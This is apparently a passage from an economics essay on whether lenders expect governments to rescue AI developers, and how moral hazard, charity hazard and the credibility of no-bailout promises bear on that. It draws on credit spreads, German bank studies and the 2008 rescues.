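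The usual assumption is that lenders recover 40% after a default and lose the other 60%. Dividing 13.14% by 0.6 gives a yearly default rate of about 22%, or roughly a two-in-three chance of default within five years. Reuters puts the five-year chance at 68%.

| | Spread (basis points) | Implied yearly default rate | Implied chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 21.9% | 67% |
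| SoftBank | 501 | 8.4% | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | 5.9% | 26% |
| Alphabet (20 November) | 94 | 1.6% | 8% |

These rates already account for any rescue that would prevent a default. If investors saw a 50% chance of a rescue, they would have to believe that CoreWeave would otherwise fail at a rate of 44% a year. If they saw a 95% chance, they would have to expect it to fail within about three months without help. CoreWeave was in trouble, since its third-quarter interest costs of $846 million were about four times its operating income, but failure within three months is hard to believe. Its spread is therefore inconsistent with investors being sure that its lenders would be rescued, though they could have seen a modest chance of it.

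The figures probably exaggerate the danger. Sellers of swaps want extra pay for a risk that could go wrong in a recession, when they can least afford it. Few people trade these swaps, so a few deals can move the price. 东方财富网's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) gives a spread of up to 1,534 basis points for CoreWeave on the same day, from a different data company, which would imply a default rate of almost 26%. Traders on the betting site Polymarket were calmer, putting the chance that CoreWeave would go bankrupt by 2029 at 28%, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). However, a company can default without going bankrupt, and the bet covers a shorter period.

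There is also little sign that the president's intervention at Nvidia reassured lenders. Shares in CoreWeave rose 22% on the day of the reinstatement, but two days later the cost of insuring the debts of CoreWeave, Oracle and Nvidia reached records, as *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reports. If lenders had read the intervention as a promise to protect them, those costs should have fallen, although they might have risen even further without it.

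Oracle provides more direct evidence about OpenAI, because OpenAI owes Oracle hundreds of billions of dollars in future payments. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target by nearly 20%. Oracle's CDS spread rose by 21 basis points that day to a record 385, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*. Investors who were certain that the government would pay OpenAI's bills would have had little reason to react. But the rise was small enough that investors may still have believed the government might help. Oracle also borrows heavily to build data centres, so it could get into trouble even if OpenAI paid on time.

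Alphabet's low spread may not reflect an implicit guarantee. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind but also has several very profitable businesses, so lenders have good reason to charge it little even if they expect no help from the government.

### Why this does not settle the matter for OpenAI and Anthropic

The government could let CoreWeave fail and still rescue a developer. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its chips would still work, and a new owner could rent them out, often to the same customers. If OpenAI failed, its models might stop running, and many of its suppliers would lose their largest customer. Rescuing OpenAI would also help those suppliers by preserving their contracts, so their high spreads are some evidence that a rescue is not widely expected, but not proof.

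A rescue can also keep a business running without repaying its lenders. When the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors in 2008 and 2009, the company's bondholders had to exchange some $27 billion of debt for a minority of the shares in the new company. An investor who expected the government to rescue OpenAI in the same way might still charge it a high interest rate, even if confident that the company would survive.

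Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has enough ordinary public bonds for an economist to compare with those of similar companies. The closest evidence comes from the vehicles that lease chips to Anthropic. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that investors in one $35 billion deal accepted 5.75% interest on senior debt guaranteed by Broadcom but wanted about 8.5% on some $4.4 billion of junior debt that depended on Anthropic. The difference adds about $121 million a year in interest on the junior debt. Some of that compensates investors for being repaid after the senior lenders, but lenders who were sure that the government would cover Anthropic's debts would not have asked for so much.

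The guarantees that Broadcom and Nvidia have given to lenders also suggest that lenders are not fully confident of government backing, because fully confident lenders would have less use for such guarantees.

The ratings agency KBRA gave Anthropic a BB+ in June 2026, one notch below the investment grade that many pension funds and insurers require. Bond-fund managers expect a similar result from the three largest agencies, and some of Anthropic's junior debt has traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). A low rating does not rule out an expected rescue, because the rating might have been lower without that expectation. To measure any effect, an economist would need a second rating that assumed no public help.

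If AI developers' credit ratings improve, the improvement could be mistaken for evidence of an implicit guarantee. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that the companies' bankers have pressed for investment-grade ratings. An agency could grant one because revenue had grown and the computing commitments looked affordable. The company would then pay lower interest because of its own finances, not because lenders expected government support.

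On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic have at most a weak implicit guarantee. Investors have some reason to think the US government would try to prevent a collapse in AI, especially after its intervention at Nvidia, but lenders do not seem to be offering the developers much lower interest rates because of it.

Part of any discount might not appear in interest rates. Anthropic owes most of its future payments to suppliers, and a supplier that expected a rescue could accept a smaller deposit, build before the customer had the money, or sign a longer contract. Those terms are often secret, and a supplier might offer the same ones just to win the business.

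Public bonds from either developer would allow a better test. If Anthropic's bonds yielded 7% while those of equally risky companies yielded 8%, investors expecting a rescue could plausibly explain the gap. Equally risky companies would be hard to find, though, since few others have revenue growing this fast and $900 billion of commitments.

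## How an expected rescue changes what developers and lenders do

Lenders who are confident of a rescue have little reason to charge a developer for risk. The developer's owners can then gamble with cheap borrowed money, keeping the profit if the gamble succeeds and leaving much of the loss to the public if it fails. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss.

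### A gamble with $100 billion of borrowed money

A developer borrows $100 billion for a year and can spend it in two ways. The safe plan returns $130 billion for certain. The risky plan returns $150 billion with 80% probability and $20 billion otherwise, which is $124 billion on average. To keep the numbers simple, the owners put in no money of their own, and lenders can see which plan the developer chooses and will accept an average repayment of $100 billion.

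If nobody will rescue the lenders, they ask for a repayment of $120 billion to finance the risky plan. They would get that 80% of the time and $20 billion otherwise, which averages $100 billion. The owners would keep $30 billion if the plan worked and nothing if it failed, or $24 billion on average. Lenders ask for a repayment of only $100 billion to finance the safe plan, so the owners choose that plan because it leaves them $30 billion.

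If a rescue is certain, lenders ask for $100 billion whichever plan the developer chooses. The risky plan now earns the owners $50 billion in four cases out of five, or $40 billion on average, so they switch to it. The public pays $80 billion in the fifth case, or $16 billion on average. Of that $16 billion, $10 billion is a transfer to the owners, who earn $40 billion instead of $30 billion. The other $6 billion is a real loss, because the risky plan returns that much less on average than the other plan.

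A rescue does not have to be certain to have this effect. If b is the chance that the government repays the lenders after a failure, and R is the repayment in billions that lenders ask for, they break even when

0.8R + 0.2[bR + (1 − b) × 20] = 100

The owners prefer the risky plan when 0.8 × (150 − R) is more than 30, or equivalently when R is below 112.5. That happens once b exceeds about 32%.

| Chance of rescue | Lenders ask for | Owners' average gain from the risky plan | Public's average cost if they choose it |
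|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120bn | $24bn | nothing |
| 32% | $112.5bn | $30bn | $6bn |
| 50% | $108.9bn | $32.9bn | $8.9bn |
| 100% | $100bn | $40bn | $16bn |

The safe plan earns the owners $30 billion in every row. These figures assume a rescue pays lenders everything the developer promised them. If it returned only the original $100 billion, the threshold would be 37.5%.

Owners who invest their own money have more to lose. Even if a rescue were certain, they would prefer the risky plan only if they borrowed more than half of the $100 billion. Anthropic has raised most of its money by selling shares, so it has less reason to gamble than a bank, which typically borrows more than 90% of what it invests. But Anthropic's take-or-pay computing contracts work much like debt.

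In practice, a developer could promise the safe plan, borrow on those terms and then switch. Lenders guard against this by reading accounts, writing conditions into the loan and taking collateral. These checks cost money, and a lender who expects a rescue has little reason to make them. If lenders could not check, they would assume the developer would choose the risky plan and always ask for $120 billion. The owners would then choose that plan even with no prospect of a rescue, because it would earn them $24 billion, compared with $10 billion from the safe one. An expected rescue therefore does the most harm where lenders would otherwise restrain the borrower. It is unclear how far they can restrain an AI developer, since it is much easier to check whether a data centre has a tenant than whether a planned model will find customers.

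### Charity hazard

A developer may also take less care to prevent accidents if it expects the public to pay for part of the damage. Economists call this charity hazard.

Suppose a developer with $200 billion of assets can spend $300 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 4% to 2%. The safeguard prevents $400 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that had to pay for the whole accident would buy it. But if the government would spend $3 billion on the emergency response and $4 billion on relief for victims, with none of it reclaimed, the developer would pay only $13 billion. The safeguard would then save it $260 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. A cheap government loan after the accident, worth perhaps $1 billion to the developer, would reduce the saving to $240 million.

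The government sends firefighters and restores power because people need them, and it may have no wish to help the developer. Courts in many US states do not let a government recover the cost of ordinary emergency services from whoever made them necessary, unless a statute allows it. For oil spills, a 1990 federal law makes the responsible company pay for the clean-up. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* briefly examines the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill and finds little public charity towards the companies at fault, although they relied at first on the government's emergency services and funds. Relief for victims lowers a developer's bill only if it replaces their claims, as the September 11 fund did.

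Trout argues that charity hazard in the AI industry depends on two conditions. The possible catastrophes must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the industry must seem so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up afterwards. He treats the first condition as met until experts can rule out more of the dangers they warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is becoming more likely to be met because administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical.

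His second condition seems stricter than necessary. A government would treat the injured and repair the grid even if it thought the developer was worthless. The industry's importance matters mainly for loans, contracts and other help that goes to the developer itself.

Trout adds that anyone who expects a regulatory backlash after an accident should expect less charity hazard. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to a backlash that hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its expansion. A developer that expects the same treatment has a strong reason to be careful, even if taxpayers would pay for an evacuation. But the backlash would also affect its competitors, so each developer has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole does.

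Evidence from publicly backed disaster insurance is mixed. Trout cites a study suggesting that the US terrorism insurance programme created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes did in other rich countries. But he also suggests that psychological quirks have kept underpriced federal flood insurance from making households careless. Both programmes are explicit guarantees, so neither directly tests what people do when they only hope for help.

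### Why a judgment-proof developer needs no rescue

A developer with only $5 billion of assets would turn down the same safeguard even if it expected no public help. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so cutting the annual chance of an accident by two percentage points saves it at most 2% of those assets, or $100 million a year.

The $7 billion of public help would not change this developer's decision, because the remaining $13 billion of damage would still be more than it could pay. Requiring it to hold more assets or buy insurance could give it a reason to install the safeguard. The developer with $200 billion already has enough assets, but billing it for the public's costs would change its decision. As OpenAI and Anthropic have become richer, charity hazard has become more relevant than the judgment-proof problem for a $20 billion accident, though either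 company would still be judgment-proof in a much larger one.

### German banks that lost their guarantees

Governments usually guarantee banks in the middle of a crisis, when it is hard to tell whether the guarantee or the crisis changed what banks did. Germany's savings banks are a clearer test because they lost a guarantee when there was no crisis. Local governments own these banks, and the state guaranteed their debts. After private banks complained to the European Commission that this was unfair, Germany and the Commission agreed on 17 July 2001 to end the guarantees. The guarantees continued to cover existing debts, as well as new debts that the banks took on before July 2005 and had to repay by the end of 2015.

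*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) studied 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. It measured each customer's safety with a Z-score, which combines figures from a company's accounts and is higher for safer companies. After the decision, the average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.5% and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The gap between borrowers' interest rates and those on safe government bonds also grew by 0.46 percentage points, although the borrowers were safer than before. A 2012 revision put that increase at 0.88 points and barely changed the other two results.

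The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers changed the most, as moral hazard would predict. The timing also supports this explanation, because a recession in Germany in 2002 and 2003 should have made the average borrower riskier.

Gropp and colleagues could not match other banks to their customers, so their figures on borrowers show only how savings banks changed over time. They did compare savings banks with 877 other German banks by estimating how close each bank was to insolvency. The savings banks became safer, while the others became riskier. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2014.

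They attribute the change to investors, who had a new reason to watch the banks. In the 12 weeks after the announcement, savings banks' bonds paid an average of 0.51 percentage points more than safe government debt, up from 0.45 in the 12 weeks before. The gap for other banks' bonds barely changed. That is a small rise to explain such a large change in lending, especially since the savings banks got about 60% of their money from customers' deposits, which were still insured.

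*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, by Tobias Körner and Isabel Schnabel, finds instead that the same savings banks took more risk after 2001, and that their borrowing costs rose because of trouble at the Landesbanken, the larger regional banks they were tied to. The two studies are hard to reconcile, because Körner and Schnabel's explanation suggests that savings banks would have riskier borrowers where the local Landesbank's credit rating had fallen further, but Gropp and colleagues found safer ones there.

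The Landesbanken lost their guarantees under the same agreement. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) compares their business loans with those of other banks. Before July 2001, the two groups lent to similar companies at similar rates. Afterwards, the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies and charged them less, and those that expected the largest fall in their credit ratings changed the most. The Landesbanken also issued large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could, and moved into securities that did badly in the financial crisis. By 2006, seven of them sponsored 8.4% of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing against loans such as mortgages.

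Their explanation is based on franchise value, or charter value, which is the future profits that owners lose if a company fails. A guarantee raises those profits by making borrowing cheaper, so it gives owners more to lose while making lenders less watchful. Suppose the developer in the $100 billion example also had future profits worth $60 billion, which its owners would lose if the risky plan failed. If a rescue were certain, the risky plan would earn them $40 billion minus a one-in-five chance of losing $60 billion, or $28 billion, so they would choose the safe plan. If the government then announced that it would guarantee this year's loans but no later ones, those future profits might fall to $40 billion. The risky plan would then be worth $32 billion, and the owners would switch to it.

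The Landesbanken were in much the same position for four years. They knew they would soon lose the benefits of the guarantee, but their lenders still had no reason to worry about bonds issued in the meantime. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end a guarantee. The Landesbanken took these risks while most of their new borrowing was still guaranteed, so the results don't show that guarantees make banks careful.

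### Banks that expected a rescue

In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter asked whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. Comparing rescued banks with the rest would not answer this, because a bank has to be in trouble before anyone rescues it. They therefore looked for things that affect the chance of a rescue but not how risky a bank is, and used regional politics. For example, rescues were less common during state elections, presumably because voters disliked them.

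A study of German bank records from 1995 to 2006 first estimated each bank's chance of a rescue if it got into trouble, then tested whether banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often. Raising the expected chance from one standard deviation below the average to one above it increased the yearly probability of serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, a 2011 working paper by the same researchers covering 3,517 banks, estimated a rise from 6.2% to 9.9%. In one version of that estimate, the expected chance of rescue rose from 38% to 89%.

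Dam and Koetter's method fails if politics also affects risk directly, for instance if politicians press banks to lend more before an election. Such pressure is most likely at the savings banks, which local governments own. But when they left those banks out, the effect was somewhat larger, so political control of savings banks cannot explain it.

The rescues came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from governments. That fits the theory well enough, because a banker has the same incentive whether he expects other banks or taxpayers to pay. But a fund run by rival banks may monitor its members more closely than a government would, so a public guarantee could have a larger effect. The result also comes mainly from small cooperative banks. Dam and Koetter found no significant effect for banks organised as public companies, the type closest to Anthropic, though they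 had few to study.

### Owners and managers usually lose everything in a rescue

Owners can be tempted to gamble by an expected rescue even if it would wipe them out. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, lost nearly all their money when the government rescued the two companies. In the $100 billion example, the owners get nothing if the risky plan fails, with or without a rescue. They gain beforehand, because the expected rescue makes their loans cheaper.

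The objection is stronger when a company is expected to make large profits. In the example, the owners choose the safe plan if a failure would cause them to lose more than $50 billion of future profits, even when lenders are certain of a rescue. Anthropic's owners have this reason for caution because their shares are valuable, but they would lose it if investors stopped expecting large profits. Owners whose shares are nearly worthless have little left to lose and can gain a lot from a risky bet. Many insolvent American savings-and-loan companies made such bets in the 1980s.

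Managers have more to lose than diversified shareholders because they cannot spread their careers across many companies. Dam and Koetter found some evidence that this matters. When regulators acted against a bank's managers, for example by limiting their responsibilities or blocking appointments, the chance of serious trouble fell by an average of 0.62 percentage points because the bank responded less to expected rescues. Fines lowered it by 0.45 points, while warnings had no effect. The result for managers did not hold under other measures of risk, but the result for fines mostly did.

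Owners and managers do not always suffer in a rescue, either. When President Trump intervened at Nvidia, the chief executive got his job back and the shareholders gained. If AI executives expect similar help, the threat of losing everything will not restrain them much.

### Competition may matter more

Developers might take the same risks even if nobody expected a rescue. Suppose a rival's more ambitious model took customers from the developer in the example, cutting the return on its safe plan from $130 billion to $120 billion. The safe plan would then earn the owners $20 billion. The risky plan would earn them $24 billion even if lenders charged enough interest to cover its full risk, so the owners would choose it.

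Trout also lists several causes of carelessness that do not depend on public help. A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research, but its competitors can use much of what it learns. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most. His longer paper cites a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's care depends on what it thinks is most likely to ruin it. A company that mainly fears a large damages claim may take more care than one with unlimited money would, while a company that mainly fears poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest. Studies of real companies fit the second case, since those with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work.

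Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI could help show whether competition or an expected rescue better explains the risks developers take, because Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, can borrow cheaply even if lenders expect no rescue. If Google DeepMind took much the same risks as OpenAI, competition would be the better explanation.

Still, a guarantee could make a race worse. Developers in a race want to spend more than they can afford, and nervous lenders are among the few people who can stop them. A guarantee for one developer could also push the others to take more risk. Fischer and colleagues cite a study of banks which found that implicit guarantees increased risk-taking by the protected banks' competitors, but not by the protected banks themselves. If OpenAI could borrow cheaply because lenders expected a rescue, a smaller developer might feel it had to take bigger risks to keep up.

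### How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

The German studies measured how banks behaved, whereas Trout argues that AI developers are subject to charity hazard but does not measure it. The German figures should not be applied to AI developers. Savings banks had capital of only about 4% of their assets before the guarantees ended, so their owners had far less of their own money at stake than Anthropic's owners do. A bank's main risk is that borrowers will not repay, which is very different from the risk that a model will help someone attack a power grid. If an expected rescue of lenders let a developer borrow enough to keep paying for safety work in a bad year, it could even make default more likely and misuse of its models less likely.

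The effect would be hard to measure at AI developers because there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas Dam and Koetter could study hundreds of troubled banks. A researcher would also need an event that changed the expected chance of a rescue without changing anything else about the companies. The week in November 2025 when OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop and officials then ruled one out comes close. Someone with access to private contracts could check whether suppliers asked developers for larger deposits after the officials spoke. But companies negotiate these contracts for months and sign few in any one week, so even a real effect might not be visible.

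## Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

A government could try to remove these incentives by promising never to rescue an AI developer. That promise is easy to make while the developers are healthy, but keeping it could do great economic damage once one of them is failing. Lenders know this, so they may go on lending as if a rescue were likely.

### Time inconsistency and the Samaritan's dilemma

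Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce beforehand but is no longer the best one to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people were sure the government would never pay for flood defences, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build on the flood plain. At each point the government does what is best for the public from then on, so the problem can arise even when the government is neither weak nor foolish.

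James Buchanan described a similar trap in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975). A Samaritan would rather help someone in need than watch them suffer, even if that person could have avoided the trouble. The person realises that help will come and makes less effort. The Samaritan could threaten to withhold help, but carrying out the threat would hurt both of them. Buchanan suggested handing the decision to an agent with instructions to be stricter than the Samaritan would be.

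Kydland and Prescott describe a government that compares costs, and Buchanan describes a Samaritan who acts out of sympathy. Officials would probably have both motives after a large AI accident, and some of the people they helped might have prepared badly. A hospital that expects emergency help if its AI model disappears has less reason to pay for a backup.

### A promise worth making and not worth keeping

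Suppose rescuing a failing developer would cost the public $50 billion and a disorderly failure would cost $120 billion. If lenders expect a rescue, they lend carelessly, and the developer has a 12% chance of failing in any year. If they expect a refusal, the chance is 4%. The public's average cost per year is the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of the rescue or disorderly failure that follows.

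| | Lenders expect a rescue | Lenders expect a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Government rescues | $6.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Government refuses | $14.4bn | $4.8bn |

A government that could bind itself in advance would choose to refuse a rescue, because the public would then pay an average of $4.8 billion a year, rather than the $6 billion it pays when lenders expect a rescue and the government provides one. But the government decides after the developer has failed, when a rescue saves $70 billion regardless of what lenders expected. Lenders can work this out, so they expect a rescue, and the public pays the higher amount. Lenders also have reason to distrust a government that sounds firm, because the table shows that the public would pay least, $2 billion a year, if the government fooled them into expecting a refusal and then rescued the developer anyway.

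The government will refuse to rescue a developer only if refusing costs less than a rescue, so one remedy is to make failure less disruptive, for example with a legal procedure that keeps a bankrupt developer's services running. A rescue would cost $50 billion, so halving the cost of failure to $60 billion would not make a refusal believable. Cutting it to $45 billion would, and the public's average cost would fall to $1.8 billion a year.

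Another remedy is to use private money before public money. If lenders had to bear the first $30 billion of the cost of a rescue, the public would pay only $20 billion. The government would still step in, but lenders would have a reason to be careful. If their caution brought the chance of failure back down to 4%, the public would pay an average of $0.8 billion a year. Even if the chance stayed at 12%, the average would be only $2.4 billion a year.

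This remedy works even if nobody believes the government would refuse a rescue, but lenders have to believe that they will lose the $30 billion. A government that fears a panic may decide to spare them, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Money that developers have already paid into a fund avoids this difficulty.

### Testing the argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The expectation of a rescue makes failure much more likely.
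2. Once a developer is failing, a rescue costs the public less than a failure.
3. Officials then choose whatever is cheaper at that point.
4. Lenders foresee what officials will do.

In the example, the expectation of a rescue triples the chance of failure. If it multiplied that chance by less than 2.4, the ratio of $120 billion to $50 billion, a binding refusal would cost the public more than a rescue. Dam and Koetter's 2011 estimates for German banks give a rough idea of the real effect. If we extend them to the full range from no expectation of rescue to certainty, the yearly chance of serious trouble rises from about 3.4% to 10.7%, roughly threefold.

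That is not far above 2.4, and it extrapolates a long way from data on small banks. If developers take risks mainly because they are racing each other, the effect could be much smaller. In that case, a government that bound itself not to rescue them would make failures more expensive without making them much rarer.

Whether a rescue is cheaper than a failure depends on how far the losses would spread. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Sherer published in May 2026 by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, argues that an AI crash would not spread the way a banking crisis does. Banks hold large amounts of each other's assets, which bankruptcy freezes. But Sherer also points out that US shares are worth more than twice the country's yearly output and that about 60% of Americans own some, so a crash would directly hurt more people than ever before. He would help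 those people without saving the companies. That is cheaper if most of the harm comes from lost jobs and savings, but it would not restore a service that had stopped working.

Officials do not always choose the cheaper option. In 1970 Congress refused to rescue the Penn Central railroad even though President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported a rescue. In March 2023 regulators guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit. Sherer believes that letting the bank's customers lose money would not have endangered other banks, and that regulators gave in to rich technology investors who spent a weekend predicting disaster. The regulators considered the danger real, and they recovered the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits through a levy on banks. If Sherer is right, lenders to AI developers have even more reason to expect a rescue,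 because officials might pay for one that the public did not need.

Lenders may also misjudge what officials will do, but companies that have been rescued once have good reason to expect another rescue. Sherer reports that US airlines, which had received public money after the attacks of September 2001, paid out 96% of their free cash flow in dividends and share buybacks in the decade before the 2020 pandemic. He infers that they were counting on another rescue, which they did receive. This evidence is suggestive at best, because many companies with no hope of a rescue also buy back their shares.

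### If one fails, would others take its place?

David Sacks challenged the premise that failure is expensive by arguing that others would take a failed developer's place (Stocktwits, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025).

In *Too Many to Fail* (2007), Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed how this reasoning can fail for banks. When one bank fails, healthy banks can buy its business and run it well. When many fail together, the survivors cannot afford to buy them all, and outside buyers would run them less well. A regulator who would close a single failed bank therefore rescues some or all of the banks when many fail together.

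The same could happen with five AI developers. If one fails alone, its rivals take over its chips and customers and the public loses $30 billion, so the government refuses a $50 billion rescue. If all five fail, nobody is left to buy them and each failure costs the public $120 billion. Rescuing all five would then cost $250 billion, compared with $600 billion for letting them fail. The government might save money by rescuing only two or three, which could then absorb the rest.

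This gives each developer a reason to copy the others. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of failing in a year. All five will fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years if their risks are unrelated, but about once in ten years if they have all made the same bet. Lenders who would lose 60% of their money if a developer failed alone need about six percentage points of extra interest to cover that risk. A developer that makes the same bet as the others can expect that if it fails, they will too, so its lenders can count on a rescue and need no extra interest. On $50 billion of debt, that saves the developer $3 billion a year.

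Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole describe a related problem in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). Some kinds of support, such as a cut in interest rates, help every borrower and do much the same damage to the economy however many of them are in trouble. Suppose a rate cut would cause $100 billion of harm, for instance through inflation, and would prevent developer failures that would each cost the public $40 billion. The central bank would not cut rates to save one or two developers, but it would to save three, because their failures would cost $120 billion. A developer would therefore be foolish to gamble alone, since it would not be rescued, but if most of its rivals are gambling, it gives up profits by staying cautious. The industry can therefore settle into a pattern where most developers are cautious or one where most gamble.

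AI developers share many risks without trying to. They all depend on the same few chip suppliers and on demand continuing to grow, and an accident at one could frighten customers away from all of them. Sherer found that six of the eight most valuable US companies in March 2026 developed language models or supplied companies that did.

But they would probably not all fail together. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses and could survive a collapse in AI revenue that ruined OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger for AI than it would be for banks, if these companies still wanted to buy AI businesses after such a collapse. Their purchases would also leave fewer companies in the industry. US merger law has a "failing firm" defence, which lets a company buy a rival that seems insolvent even if the law would otherwise forbid the purchase. Cheryl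 Block, whose work an earlier section described, counts this defence as a covert bailout.

### The national-security motive

A government may want to save a company even if its failure would hurt nobody else in the economy. Sherer calls the 1971 rescue of Lockheed, which received $250 million in loan guarantees, perhaps the purest example. He expects AI companies to argue for rescue in the same way by pointing to China, and he rejects that argument. Chinese competition may threaten the companies' profits, but he doubts that it threatens Americans in general.

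Officials may disagree with him. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and as a driver of the stock market.

If the government valued keeping a developer in American hands at $40 billion, a disorderly failure would cost $160 billion instead of $120 billion. A better bankruptcy procedure might cut the economic part to $45 billion, but a $50 billion rescue would still look attractive against the total of $85 billion. Sacks's point weakens this case for a rescue, because the armed forces can switch to another American developer if only one has failed. The government could also keep what it needs by buying the models and hiring the staff, without repaying any lenders.

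Public ownership might give the government another reason to rescue a developer. OpenAI has offered the government a 5% stake. The Townhall opinion column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that such stakes give companies a reason to expect a rescue, because the government might not let a business it partly owns fail.

### Reputation and deliberate ambiguity

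A government might refuse a rescue so that lenders believe it next time. In the example, refusing costs the public $70 billion more than a rescue. If the refusal convinced lenders for good, the public would save $1.2 billion a year for each remaining developer. With four similar developers left, the refusal would pay for itself in about 15 years, longer than any president can serve. Reputation is more useful to a bank regulator, who deals with thousands of banks and can show resolve by letting a small one fail.

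Officials may care more about their reputation with voters. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the Obama administration suffered because people thought it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies. Fear of similar blame could make a politician refuse a rescue even when it would save the public money. But voters also punish governments for recessions, so this fear may fade as a crisis gets worse.

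Central banks have sometimes tried to keep lenders guessing about whether there will be a rescue, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. It can work for a while. Suppose lenders see a 50% chance of a rescue and the chance of failure is therefore 8%, halfway between 4% and 12%. If the government always rescues in the end, the public pays only $4 billion a year on average. But after the first rescue, lenders will expect the government to do the same again.

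To keep lenders unsure of a rescue, the government has to refuse about half the time. A failure then costs the public $85 billion on average, so at an 8% chance of failure each year, the expected cost is $6.8 billion a year. That is worse than either always rescuing or always refusing, because lenders are still fairly careless and some failures are still disorderly.

### Lehman and AIG

US officials tried something like this in 2008. After helping JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns in March, they gave lenders to other investment banks no clear idea of what to expect. According to Sherer, anger over that rescue and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was central to the decision to let Lehman Brothers fail. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

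The refusals ended the next day, 16 September, when the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurance company AIG up to $85 billion in exchange for almost 80% of its shares. AIG had sold credit default swaps to banks around the world, and its failure would have left them with the losses those swaps covered. The government's commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion. The same day as the AIG loan, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares had fallen below $1, the value savers relied on them to keep. Three days later the Treasury guaranteed such funds, and on 3 October Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system.

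Officials seem to have stopped refusing rescues as soon as they saw the damage, as the theory predicts. But Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later said that it could not legally have saved Lehman, which had too little collateral for the loan it needed. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball concluded from Lehman's accounts that it had enough. If Ball is right, the government chose to refuse a rescue and reversed its policy within a day, whereas on Bernanke's account it had no choice, because the law prevented a rescue despite the enormous damage that followed.

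The refusal to rescue Lehman may still have had a lasting effect. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that lenders charged the largest US banks much more for the same risk after Lehman failed. New rules for failing banks came into force over the same years, so the refusal cannot explain the whole increase.

### What the law now forbids

The AIG loan relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which then let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed that power. The Federal Reserve can now make emergency loans only through a programme with broad eligibility and with the Treasury secretary's approval. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers or set up a programme to save a particular company from bankruptcy.

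A loan to OpenAI alone, like the one to AIG, would therefore be illegal. But under a rule that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015, a programme can count as broad if at least five companies are eligible, and Sacks counted at least five major developers. If they all ran short of cash at the same time, a programme that bought the bonds of solvent AI companies might meet the requirements. The law leaves more room for a rescue when many developers are in trouble, which is the case that worried Acharya and Yorulmazer, than when one fails alone and a government has least reason to intervene. It also doesn't limit interest rate cuts.

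Congress can lift a ban on rescues when it becomes inconvenient. In September 2008, the Treasury used its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which exists to steady the dollar, to guarantee money-market funds. Congress banned any repeat two weeks later, but suspended the ban when the pandemic struck in March 2020. It also gave the Treasury $454 billion to support emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which then bought the bonds of ordinary companies.

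Officials can also stretch the powers they already have. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers. Eight days later President Bush announced loans to General Motors and Chrysler from the $700 billion that Congress had approved for financial institutions.

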